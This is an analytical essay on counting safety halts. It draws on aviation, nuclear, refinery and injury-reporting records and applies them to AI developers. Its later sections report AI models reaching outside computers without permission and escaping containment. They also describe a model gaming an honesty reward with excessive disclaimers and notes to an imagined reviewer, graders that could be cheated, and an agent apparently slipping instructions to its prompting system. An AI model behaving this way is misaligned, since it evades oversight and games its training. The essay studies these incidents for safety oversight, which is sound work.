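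It is also unclear what happened next, and Graban asked for help finding out in Lean Blog's *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026). Former Ford people had told him that the company's culture improved after 2006 and later slipped back, but almost all his contacts among its former specialists had left between 2003 and 2008, so their accounts were mostly secondhand.

### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

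Unlike the car factories, airlines have a count of occasions when a halt was warranted that doesn't depend on the people who decide whether to act. An approach to a runway is unstable if the aircraft's speed, rate of descent or position is outside the airline's limits at a set height. Airline rules then typically require a go-around, in which the pilots break off the landing and climb away to try again. They can do this without asking anyone. Recorders on the aircraft log its speed and height, so analysts can find unstable approaches whether or not the crew reported them.

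*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, says that 3.5% to 4% of all approaches are unstable and that crews land anyway in 95% to 97% of those cases. Blajev and Curtis took these figures from earlier studies, which they called "somewhat subjective" but consistent with one another. A separate Flight Safety Foundation article cites Airbus and the US Federal Aviation Administration for nearly the same result, with 2% to 3% of unstable approaches ending in a go-around.

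A bare count of halts can hide how often people should have halted but didn't. Suppose that 3.5% of a million landing approaches are unstable, and that crews go around on 3% of those. An airline that announced these 1,050 go-arounds would sound cautious, although its crews had also completed 33,950 landings that its rules told them to abandon. In those cases, the pilots' authority to go around is nominal in the sense defined earlier. They know they have it, they control the aircraft, and nobody overrides them, so the failure is almost entirely in noticing that the approach is unstable or in invoking the authority. Blajev and Curtis treat it mainly as a failure to invoke, and describe crews who knowingly broke company policy.

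The total number of go-arounds is a poor substitute for this rate. *Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (2024) reports that go-arounds at 30 major US airports rose from 0.3% of arrivals in the years before the pandemic to 0.4% in 2021–22. This may be because pilots became more willing to abandon bad approaches or because there were more bad approaches. The total also includes go-arounds for other reasons, such as an air traffic controller needing more space between aircraft. If the Flight Safety Foundation's figures hold at those airports, unstable approaches lead to go-arounds on only 0.1% to 0.2% of arrivals, so a large share of the total is unrelated to whether pilots follow the rule.

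Later figures are a little better. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint body of the US government and the aviation industry, reports in *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024) that pilots still go around on fewer than 5% of unstable approaches. For approaches CAST classed as "egregious", the rate had recently risen to 18%. Pilots are therefore more likely to go around when the danger is greater, but they still land from more than four in five egregious approaches.

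Pilots might reply that many of these occasions didn't warrant a go-around. Most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, and Blajev and Curtis found that pilots did not consider the criteria realistic. Crews also reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, so a rule that demanded too many go-arounds could make flying more dangerous. Blajev and Curtis accepted part of this argument and proposed new criteria.

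The number of landings that call for a go-around depends heavily on where an airline sets its limits, as Air Canada's figures show. The airline kept its target of a stable approach by 500 feet but lowered the limit at which a crew must go around to 200 feet, so that crews had time to correct the approach. It also set a new limit on how far along the runway an aircraft may touch down. Between 2021 and 2023, 153 of its landings touched down more than 3,000 feet along the runway, but only two touched down beyond the new limit. Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* describes this as a 99% reduction in exposure to go-arounds. That reduction comes from the new definition and would appear even if pilots flew exactly as before.

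The airline also reports a 74% fall in unstable approaches that continued to a landing, although the rates in its own table, 1.10 in 2019 and 0.36 later, give a fall of 67%. Some of the improvement is probably real, because the rate of aircraft flying well above the correct descent path also fell, from 1.65 to 0.37. But an outsider comparing the two periods would need to apply one definition to both. Anyone comparing an AI developer's halts before and after it rewrites its safety framework would face the same difficulty.

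An organization can have the data without anyone looking at it. Blajev and Curtis found that airline managers were generally disengaged from the problem and knew little about its effect on accidents. Only 164 of 880 visits to their survey for managers led to a completed form. They recommended that airlines set targets for how often crews follow the go-around rule, and that managers follow up on every unstable landing without punishing the crew.

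### Records of refused work

Most workplaces have nothing like a flight recorder, so they can log only what workers do. At Shell's oil refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana, the union branch and site managers developed a stop-work process together. Their work inspired United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a guide for union branches that want to negotiate such a process.

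Under the guide's model agreement, every use of stop-work authority, "including threatened use", goes into the site's electronic reporting system, and a joint union-management committee reviews the entries. Threats are worth recording because a worker who says "I'll stop this job unless you fix that valve" may get the valve fixed without a stoppage, and a log of stoppages alone would omit this successful use of the authority.

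The guide also quotes an agreement with the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs that sends disputes to an arbitrator, who decides whether the worker acted in good faith and whether the unsafe condition existed. Readers of a count of halts need to know whether the halts were warranted, and at least in the disputed cases, someone outside the company decides that.

California goes further for its oil refineries. Under a 2017 rule, any employee may recommend shutting down a process, and the qualified operator in charge of a unit may shut it down without asking management. The refinery has to record the recommendations, the shutdowns, and any written hazard reports, including its response to them. A reader with access to these records could work out how often a recommendation leads to a shutdown. The hazard reports also provide a partial list of occasions when someone noticed a danger but may not have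 tried to stop the work.

Who receives a report also affects the count. Offshore workers in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, may refuse a task they believe is dangerous. Under the procedure in *Work Refusals*, published by the province's offshore energy regulator, C-NLOER, the worker first tells the supervisor, who can try to fix the problem. The matter goes to a joint safety committee only if the supervisor can't resolve it, and the committee then notifies the regulator. If the committee can't resolve it, one of the regulator's safety officers investigates and makes a binding decision.

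A public register built from those notifications leaves out every refusal that a supervisor settled. A year with few entries could mean that supervisors deal with dangers promptly, that workers don't dare to refuse, or that supervisors talk workers out of refusing. The register is much better evidence of what happens after a dispute begins, because an official outside the company has ruled on the unresolved cases.

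All these records include only cases where somebody spoke up. Nobody on the rig invoked stop-work authority on the day of the Macondo blowout, so even a complete log would have had no entry for that day.

### Counting occasions at an AI developer

An AI developer may be able to do better, because computers already record much of the work. Automated monitoring is one source of occasions. OpenAI uses a model to review the actions of its internal AI coding agents. Over about five months, the model reviewed tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps through a task), according to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers, and none reached the highest level.

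Many of those 1,000 alerts don't count as occasions that warranted a halt, because OpenAI's own staff triggered them by deliberately provoking bad behaviour as a test. Whether others count is a matter of judgement. In *How we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI says a model in one episode seemed extremely confused rather than seriously trying to slip instructions to the system that was prompting it, but one reader disputed this. If the developer alone decides which alerts were serious, the count of warranted occasions is no more independent than the count of halts. An outside reviewer could classify a random sample of the alerts instead.

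A second source is failed evaluations. When a test result requires stronger safeguards under a developer's safety framework, outsiders can use its date to ask what work continued afterwards. OpenAI's "Critical" finding for Astra is one such result. This source is limited by the testing, since a developer that runs fewer tests will find fewer failures.

Missed safeguards are a third kind of occasion for a halt. Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It makes most sense to count these chats as one occasion rather than 133 million, because a single decision to stop them or restore the filters would have dealt with all of them. If the same incident also sets off an alert and causes a failed evaluation, the developer should still count it once.

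None of these sources will catch every danger, but comparing two of them can give a rough estimate of how many they both miss. Ecologists estimate animal populations in this way, by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. Suppose a monitor finds 40 serious incidents, staff report 20, and 10 are on both lists. The monitor caught half of the incidents that staff reported. If it also caught half of all incidents, there were about 80, of which 30 are on neither list. The method assumes that the two sources find incidents independently. In practice both will tend to find the obvious ones, so the true number is probably higher. OpenAI already has the data for such an estimate, since it compared its monitor with employee reports and found that the monitor did better.

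No developer appears to publish a count of its halts, let alone of the occasions when it could have halted. Outsiders get individual stories instead, such as OpenAI's decision to take down a popular internal system for more testing, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. A company can choose which stories to tell, and outsiders don't know how many similar occasions ended without a halt.

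Publishing such numbers is clearly feasible. Anthropic already publishes half-yearly figures for other safety work on its Transparency Hub, including the 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation it sent to the US national clearinghouse between January and June 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it also publishes Risk Reports with only some redactions and aims to have outside experts review them. A count of halts would fit in those reports. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, wants developers to track how many internal reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often reporters suffer retaliation, and to publish how their reporting systems are used. It notes that Anthropic has already given some of this information informally to the independent evaluator METR. A developer that can count whistleblowing reports can also count invocations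 of a halt right, though the two are different.

### Rare, large halts

Statistics may be poorly suited to the halts that matter most. A developer might have reason to stop its largest training run once in five years, each case would be different, and one or two events are too few to calculate a meaningful rate.

That is right about rates, and it also means that an absence of halts is weak evidence for a long time. With 0.2 warranted occasions a year, and the 80% and 5% used above, it would take about 15 years without a halt to reach a likelihood ratio of 10 against a real right, which is too long to wait. Five similar developers would together reach that ratio in about three years, but this would only be evidence that they don't all have real halt rights, and it wouldn't identify which ones do.

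A single large halt, however, can be strong evidence, with a ratio of about 14 in the table. A developer can't describe every paused experiment, but halts of its largest runs are rare enough to explain in detail, including who ordered each one, who objected and what had changed when the work resumed. It can also describe occasions when a halt was warranted but nobody stopped, although it has much less reason to.

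A more serious problem is that the Poisson calculation treats occasions as independent. Six occasions in a year might all come from one badly behaved model, and one vice-president might decide about all of them together. With only one decision, the chance of no halts is 20% if the right is real and 95% if it is nominal, so the ratio against a real right is less than 5 instead of 90. Outsiders should therefore count separate decisions where they can, and treat a run of related alerts as one decision.

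Small halts are common enough to count, and the CAST figures offer some support for using them to fill the gap. Pilots went around more often on the worst approaches, so a low rate on minor occasions may understate what people would do in a serious one. But a go-around takes roughly the same few minutes and some fuel however bad the approach was. At an AI developer, the most dangerous occasions are likely to involve the largest models, where a halt costs the most and, if Aghion and Tirole's model carries over, executives scrutinize the decision most closely. Fifty halts of small experiments would therefore be good evidence that engineers notice problems and feel free to act on them, but much weaker evidence that any of those engineers could stop the company's largest run.

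## How counts of stoppages are distorted

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it measures. Economists call a similar idea Goodhart's law. For example, fifty halts of small experiments would be weak evidence that a developer would use its halt right, and even weaker if a manager had asked staff for fifty.

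A count of halts could become misleading in four ways, only some of which require anyone to lie. Staff might avoid stopping work because a stop would count against them, or report stops only to meet a quota. They might record a stop as something else, or the reverse. Or managers might narrow the rule for when work must stop.

### Rewarding one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmström and Milgrom modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A reward for a measured task draws more effort to it, and takes effort away from the others if they compete for the worker's attention. With two tasks and a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best reward for each unit of effort on the measured task is

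b = V₁ − s × V₂

where V₁ is the value to the employer of another unit of effort on the measured task, V₂ is the value of another unit on the unmeasured one, and s is how much effort the unmeasured task loses for each unit the measured task gains.

Suppose a nuclear plant's managers can count shutdowns but can't tell how often operators failed to shut down when they should have. The managers value a unit of effort spent avoiding needless shutdowns at 1, and a unit spent making necessary shutdowns promptly at 4. If each unit of the first kind of effort reduces the second by 0.3 units, the best reward for a low count is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so the managers should not reward a low count at all. If the first kind of effort didn't reduce the second, the best reward would be 1. The model assumes that workers put some effort into both tasks without a reward for either, which seems reasonable for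 reactor operators.

The case against rewarding a low count therefore depends heavily on s, the degree to which trying to avoid needless stops makes people slower to order necessary ones. The US nuclear industry and its regulator have disagreed about this since the 1980s.

### When a shutdown counts against a nuclear plant

A scram is a rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The reactor's protection system can start one automatically, or an operator can start one by hand. A manual scram is much like invoking a halt right. In July 1985 Zack Pate, president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, warned the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission against pressing plants to reduce scrams. Pate wrote that the industry could not risk having any operator worry about starting a scram that seemed warranted.

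Pate wrote again in September 1989. INPO had reviewed 61 recent NRC assessments of plants and found that 37 mentioned automatic scrams, often implying that the plant should have fewer. In several events since early 1988, operators had been slow to scram by hand, though Pate conceded that INPO couldn't directly attribute the delays to NRC pressure. He asked the NRC to stop tracking and publishing manual scrams, which INPO itself did not publish. In a memo to the commissioners, *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*, Taylor (1989) reported that NRC staff generally disagreed that they were misusing the figures but planned to clarify their guidance.

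INPO also wanted the NRC to leave such indicators largely to the industry, so its safety argument suited its interests. But counting only automatic scrams does give an operator who sees one coming a reason to shut the reactor down first, and shutting down unnecessarily is a safer mistake than waiting too long. The disadvantage is that these manual shutdowns could lower the count without the reactor running any better.

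The NRC still counts both kinds. Its indicator is the number of unplanned scrams over the previous four quarters per 7,000 hours the reactor spent critical, meaning sustaining a chain reaction. A reactor running at 80% of capacity accumulates about that many hours in a year. According to NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), a value above 3 may bring closer oversight, one above 6 brings specific NRC action, and one above 25 represents an unacceptable loss of safety margin. A reactor with 7,000 critical hours and three scrams is exactly at the first limit, so its operator has more reason to hesitate over a fourth scram than over the first.

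Industry representatives raised the concern again in March 2000 and proposed that plants instead count "unplanned reactor shutdowns". NRC's *Changes to the Unplanned Scram* (2000) defined these as shutdowns by any means, in response to abnormal conditions, that took no more than 15 minutes. A group of plants volunteered to report both counts for six months from October 2000.

The two indicators identified the same eight scrams during the trial. NRC staff then reviewed all 92 scrams that the industry had reported in 2000 and found 13 that the new indicator would probably have missed. A simple clarification would have recovered six of them, but nobody could find one for the other seven. According to NRC's *Results of the Pilot Test of the Proposed Changes* (2002), the agency also concluded that the new indicator did nothing to resolve the worry about operators hesitating, and it kept the old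 one.

The trial tested whether two definitions would cover the same events. It could not have settled whether counting manual scrams makes operators hesitate. The NRC kept judging the volunteer plants by the old indicator throughout and set no limits for the new one, so operators had the same reasons to avoid a scram as before. Eight scrams would also have been too few to reveal a change in behaviour.

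The industry now relies on the full count when that helps its case. In April 2026 its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposed abolishing a second indicator that covers scrams with complications. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) gives as one reason that the main indicator already counts every unplanned scram, manual or automatic.

To check that plants report honestly, NRC (2024) tells inspectors to compare the number of scrams a plant reports for the indicator with the number in its separate event reports. This catches scrams the plant left out of the count, but not cases where an operator should have ordered a scram and didn't. To find those cases, a reviewer would have to go through the instrument records of each serious event, work out when a scram became necessary, and see how long the operator took.

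### Bonuses for low injury rates

Workplace injury records provide more evidence of suppression. Walter Cardin was safety manager for a contractor at nuclear sites of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company. He gave false information about injuries, and the contractor used the resulting injury rates to collect more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses. In April 2013 a judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee, *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced*, 2013). *Jail sentence for falsification* (World Nuclear News) reports that evidence was presented at trial of more than 80 injuries he had not properly recorded, and that the contractor had already paid back some $6.2 million.

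One conviction doesn't show how common this is. *Workplace Safety and Health*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a survey of health practitioners who treat injured workers. Of those surveyed, 67% said they had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury, and 53% said they had felt pressure from company officials to play injuries down. More than a third said a company official or a worker had asked them for treatment that was inadequate but would keep an injury out of the records.

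Some of the pressure came from workers. Among practitioners who had felt pressure, 61% knew of a bonus or prize scheme at a site whose workers they treated, compared with 41% of those who had felt none. The difference is fairly modest, and larger or more dangerous sites might have both more schemes and more pressure. But when a whole team loses its prize because one member reports an injury, colleagues have an obvious reason to pressure that person.

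GAO later found only two studies that had directly tested whether incentive schemes affect injury reporting, and neither detected an effect (*Workplace Safety and Health*, 2012). One studied rewards for low injury rates by asking nurses in two states how often their colleagues reported injuries. The other studied rewards for safe behaviour. Both relied on workers' perceptions, and workers may not know about injuries that their colleagues hid. The conviction shows that a large bonus can lead to fraud, but the evidence doesn't show how much ordinary prizes reduce reporting.

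GAO also cited the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery tied bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions. The bonuses may not have caused this fear, but they rewarded low rates of everyday injuries, which are a poor measure of the danger of an explosion.

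An outsider can best detect missing injuries by comparing records from different sources. Galizzi, Miesmaa and colleagues found that at four health care facilities, the injury logs required by the federal safety agency OSHA accounted for only a third of the workers' compensation records. OSHA's own audits had found that more than 90% of cases were recorded accurately. But inspectors interviewed workers only about half the time, often two years after the injury, and the rest of their evidence came from the employer. If an employer leaves an injury out of all its records, comparing those records won't reveal it. According to BCSP SHIFT's *Does OSHA's Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation*, a later review of OSHA's inspections suggested that the error rate could be as high as 66%.

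Looking for the hazards directly is better still. Pate's 1989 letter describes a nuclear station where the NRC's regional office had pushed for a smaller backlog of repair requests, and staff became reluctant to submit them. INPO's evaluators walked around the plant, listed the defects they found, and compared their list with the station's system. An exceptionally large share of the defects were missing from the system.

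### Quotas and pencil-whipping

A quota can inflate the count. Many companies ask workers to watch a colleague do a job and note any hazards on a card. If each worker must hand in five cards a week, someone short of time on Friday afternoon may fill in all five without watching anybody. Safety managers call this pencil-whipping. Workers who do it are only meeting the quota, so the number of cards doesn't measure how often they look for hazards.

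Workers who make up cards tend to hand in exactly the required number, shortly before the deadline, with similar wording and few hazards. Suppose workers submit 500 cards a week, and an auditor who watches a random sample of the same jobs finds a hazard in one in ten. About 50 cards should list a hazard if workers filled them in honestly. If only five do, most of the cards are probably invented, or workers saw hazards but didn't dare to write them down. The auditor would have to talk to workers to find out which.

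Some rewards are less likely to produce this problem. GAO estimated that 14% of US manufacturers rewarded safe behaviour. One of them gave a prize for the month's best safety suggestion, which a worker couldn't win by handing in many poor ones.

Padding may be harmless if the extra activity is useful in itself. The NRC measures how often nuclear plants make the right decisions in emergency drills, and expects at least 90% over two years. A plant with five failures in 40 decisions scores 87.5%. If it runs more drills and makes another 80 decisions correctly, its score rises to almost 96%. NRC staff considered limiting how many decisions could count, but concluded that they wanted the extra practice. An extra halt drill at an AI developer might also provide useful practice, unlike a made-up safety card.

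### A stop by another name

A count also changes when people relabel events. OSHA doesn't require employers to record injuries that need only first aid. One practitioner told GAO about a manager who took an injured worker from one provider to another until one certified that first aid was enough. Researchers and union representatives also told GAO that some businesses hire independent contractors to avoid recording their injuries. Both practices lower the published injury rate without reducing the number of injuries.

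Time limits create another opportunity to distort counts. The NRC counts a change of more than 20% in a reactor's power as unplanned only if it begins within 72 hours after a problem is discovered. A plant that finds a fault on Monday morning can therefore avoid an unplanned change by waiting until Friday to reduce power. Waiting may be safe, and there is no sign in NRC documents that plants wait for this reason. A reader with the dates could check by plotting the delays. If many power changes began just after 72 hours and few just before, plants would probably be timing them to avoid the count.

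People can argue for years over even an apparently simple definition. Four of the eight questions that plants have sent the NRC about its indicators since 2022 concerned scrams with complications, according to Riti. The NRC's log of such questions includes a case headed "One-Time Exemption" about scrams during an upgrade of turbine controls at the Grand Gulf plant. A reader who sees only the total can't judge whether there were good reasons for an exemption, but a public log of rulings at least lets the reader find out which events the regulator and the plant argued over.

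Relabelling can also inflate a count. A company that wants to seem cautious could describe a routine maintenance pause as a safety stop because someone also inspected a guard rail during it. To catch this, an auditor could ask whether the pause was scheduled before anyone mentioned safety.

### Fewer occasions by definition

A company can also improve its record by changing the rule for when it must stop, as Air Canada partly did with its new landing limits. If the NRC had adopted the replacement indicator, the industry's total for 2000 would have been about 79 scrams instead of 92, a 14% improvement even though no reactor would have run more safely. Changes to OSHA's record-keeping rules in 1995 and 2001 may also have contributed to the fall in construction injuries, according to EHS Today's *National Injury Stats May Underestimate Construction Injuries*.

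Failing to update a rule as conditions change can have the same effect. OSHA had not updated its list of high-hazard industries since 2002, and GAO found that a current list would have added eight industries, including amusement parks and industrial laundries. Because these industries were not listed, OSHA could not select their worksites for audits of injury records.

The NRC staff's method is a good way to detect this distortion. They applied the old and new definitions to the same 92 events and examined each event that only the old definition counted. An AI developer that changes its rule for when a halt is warranted could publish the counts under both rules for a year, with a sentence about each occasion that only the old rule counts.

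### What to look for at an AI developer

What follows is inference from these other industries.

Large training runs stop and restart for ordinary reasons, such as failed chips and software errors. A developer that wanted a high count could label some of these stops as safety halts. It could also halt many small runs while the run that will produce its next leading model continues. Forty halts of 100-chip runs, each lasting five hours, add up to 20,000 idle chip-hours. Halting a 50,000-chip run for one day adds up to 1.2 million, or 60 times as many. A developer should therefore publish the idle chip-hours from each halt as well as the number of halts.

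Suppression would be harder to see. An engineer might write in a chat channel that a test result looks bad and ask whether the run should stop. The team leader replies that it finishes on Friday and they can look at it then, and the engineer lets it go. The developer can truthfully report zero invocations and zero overrides. It would also report zero if the leader had fixed the problem in ten minutes. The United Steelworkers' model agreement covers threats to stop work, but this engineer only asked a question. An auditor would have to read a sample of the messages to tell these cases apart.

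Narrowing the rule for when to halt may be the easiest way to distort the count, because developers write their own safety frameworks and have already rewritten them. For example, OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents raised no alert at the highest level in about five months. If the rule had required a halt only at that level, OpenAI would have had no warranted occasions to halt during those months, and nobody could have accused it of missing one.

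Nuclear plant operators want a low count of scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns), but an AI developer may have reasons to want either a high or a low count of halts. Safety advocates might take a count of zero as a sign that nobody dares to stop anything, while customers might take a high count as a sign that the models are dangerous. Within one company, team leaders with deadlines might discourage halts of important runs while the people who write its safety reports look for more halts to include. The published count would then contain many small halts and no large ones, a pattern that should make outsiders suspicious.

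### Which remedies help

The simplest remedy is to set no target, which removes the need for pencil-whipping, but pressure can continue without a formal target. In February 1988 the NRC told its staff how to use performance indicators carefully, and INPO complained the following year that regional staff were still using them to press plants. The trade press had also attributed one unit's place on the NRC's list of problem plants to its scrams. Even if an AI developer promises not to judge teams by their halts, journalists and investors may still judge the company by them.

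Automatic logging removes the choice of whether to record a stop. A system that runs training jobs can record when a run stopped, who gave the command and when it resumed. It can't determine why the run was stopped, so somebody still has to enter a reason, preferably before anyone knows whether the halt will look good or bad. Logs also omit every conversation about halting that ended without a command.

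Two indicators are harder to manipulate than one. The NRC worried that a plant could reach a 90% success rate in emergency drills by coaching a single team and using it every year. It therefore added a second indicator, the share of key emergency staff who take part in drills, and expects at least 80%. A drill counts towards participation only if it also counts towards the success rate, so a plant that brings in inexperienced staff to raise one number risks lowering the other. A developer could pair its number of halts with the share of warranted occasions on which staff stopped work. Suppressing halts would lower the share, and inflating them would add false alarms. But the developer could still raise the share by defining "warranted" more narrowly, which would also make it look as if there were fewer dangers.

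Short accounts of individual halts are harder to fake than a total count because they contain details that someone who was there can dispute. A developer could avoid picking only the flattering cases by committing in advance to describe every halt of more than a day on its ten largest runs.

The people involved may be less candid if they know the public will read the account. US airlines address this with protected reports. A committee with one member each from the airline, the regulator and the employees reviews the reports case by case. Once it accepts a report, the law shields the employee and the airline from punishment, with exceptions such as lying or deliberately disregarding safety. Joseph Leimkuhler, an oil company executive, recommended the scheme for offshore rigs in the National Academies' *The Human Factors of Process Safety and Worker Empowerment* (2018), and said that at one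 meeting he couldn't tell which member represented whom. The law also protects accepted reports from freedom of information requests, so the scheme encourages candour partly by keeping the reports from the public. A developer could publish short accounts and let a reviewer read the full ones.

An auditor with enough access can catch most of the distortions by sampling, which doesn't take much work. If a tenth of the halts in a log are really ordinary restarts, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). Finding halts that are missing from the log takes more work, because the auditor has to start from alerts, messages and interviews. To avoid the problems with OSHA's audits, the auditor should talk to staff within weeks and replace anyone who is unavailable with another randomly chosen person.

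### Whether to publish a count at all

INPO's argument about manual scrams implies that publishing a count can do more harm than good. One operator who hesitates at the wrong moment could damage a reactor core, and no gain in public understanding would make up for that. INPO couldn't trace any delay to the count, but this is weak evidence that the count caused none, since an operator who delayed a scram to protect the plant's numbers would be unlikely to admit it.

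The harm has to be weighed against the possible benefits of publication. In the earlier worked example, a warranted halt had about a 0.22 chance of succeeding. Suppose publication lowers the chance that staff invoke the right from 0.5 to 0.45, but also makes managers more reluctant to restart work early, which raises the chance that a halt holds from 0.8 to 0.9. A warranted halt still has about a 0.22 chance of succeeding. Publication would then inform outsiders without doing harm. If managers behaved exactly as before, the chance of success would fall to 0.19, and informing the public would have made the developer's models slightly more dangerous.

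Publishing the number of invocations mainly puts pressure on the engineers who might add to it. A developer worried about discouraging them could give the full count to an auditor and publish only accounts of large halts and the number of overrides, which puts pressure on managers instead. Managers could still keep overrides low by talking engineers out of invoking the right, so the auditor would also need to read the chat messages.

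## The halts AI developers disclosed in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed about ten halts and delays in 2026, including some large halts. Many came after models that the companies were training or testing had reached the internet or outside computers without permission. Most of the details come from the companies themselves, chiefly from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Several of the halts involve reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks and the software that runs and grades them.

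| Began | Company | What stopped | When it resumed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Training of Mythos Preview, with three days of work discarded | From an earlier copy; date not public | 31 August |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to reinforcement-learning environments | After about a month | 31 August |
| Late July | OpenAI | Research use of leading models that could run code or reach the internet | Partly "fairly quickly", the rest case by case | 18 August |
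| Late July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After two weeks | 18 August |
| Date not public | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | 28 August | 18 August |
| July or August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | By 31 August | 31 August |
| July or August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Mostly after several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | 31 August |
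| 7 August | OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Released 3 September | 7 August |
| 20 September | OpenAI | One training run, then all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 1 October, but OpenAI abandoned the first run | 25 September |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Not before January | 30 November |

OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. It reported the restart on 1 September and said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI did not say when the hold began. The hold was longer than the two-week pause and probably began no earlier than 20 July, when OpenAI discovered its models' part in the Hugging Face attack, so it probably lasted between two weeks and 39 days. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted"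 it, so it is unclear whether the run had started before the hold.

Anthropic's month-long freeze in April may have been a maintenance project rather than a halt in training. The company stopped changing its training environments, but it did not say that it stopped training models in them. It used the month to rebuild the system and review the environments, and it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards a model could win by cheating.

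Companies can also release a model in a restricted form, as Anthropic did in June with a safer version of Mythos. A manager there called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Restricting a release shows some willingness to give up revenue for safety, but it isn't a halt.

### Who ordered the halts

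Neither company has named anyone who ordered a halt. Both write "we paused" or "we froze", which could refer to an engineer, a team leader or the chief executive. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Micah Carroll, a preparedness lead at OpenAI, wrote in September that the company's most capable models remained stopped. That doesn't mean Carroll ordered the halt or had the authority to order it.

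The size of the halts suggests that top executives approved most of them. A team might be able to discard three days of a training run without executive approval, but a company is unlikely to postpone its next model or stop all training of its best models unless its chief executive agrees.

Less senior staff may have ordered the February rollback. Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic then went back to a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits. The people watching the run are the most likely to have proposed this, but Anthropic has not said who did or whether anyone objected.

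In September, OpenAI stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest, according to its report, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). An automatic shutdown had failed and somebody stopped the run by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). That person was probably an engineer on duty rather than an executive, and acted days before the public heard about the incident. This may be the closest case on record to ordinary staff invoking a halt right at a leading developer. But there is no sign that anyone wanted the run to continue, so the case doesn't show what would happen if an executive wanted it to.

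Starting in early April, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, "where necessary". The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. This suggests that a team below the chief executive could interrupt other teams' work, at least with leadership's support. However, most of the interrupted work was on products, and a team that can delay a product feature may not be able to stop a training run.

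### Before or after harm

The summer halts came after harm had occurred. OpenAI wrote in its own posts that it stopped some research use of its models immediately after the Hugging Face incident, and that it later paused training for two weeks to strengthen its defences. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), so it may have planned some of them before the incident.

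Anthropic also paused its evaluations and higher-risk environments after its July incidents. On 14 August it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The higher-risk environments were probably still paused at the time. The statement and the pause are compatible, since pausing some environments is a smaller step than pausing a model, but until 31 August readers would have thought that only OpenAI had stopped any training.

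OpenAI slowed work on Astra before the model had caused any known harm. Its tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and its *Preparedness Framework* required it to hold back development until it had suitable safeguards. This is fairly good evidence that the company would follow a written rule that put it at some disadvantage. But it announced its rewrite of the framework eleven days later.

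Anthropic's February and April actions also came before any publicly known incident. But a model that cheats its graders is both more dangerous and a worse product, so a company that cared only about sales might also discard three days of training to remove the behavior. For outsiders, the rollback is therefore weaker evidence that safety motivates the company than a halt with no commercial benefit would be.

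The November delay is the clearest case of a company acting early. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the delay was not prompted by any incident, or by a credible concern that one had occurred, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. But the decision followed months of incidents at both companies and public calls to slow down, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would do without public attention.

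### What the halts cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of pausing.

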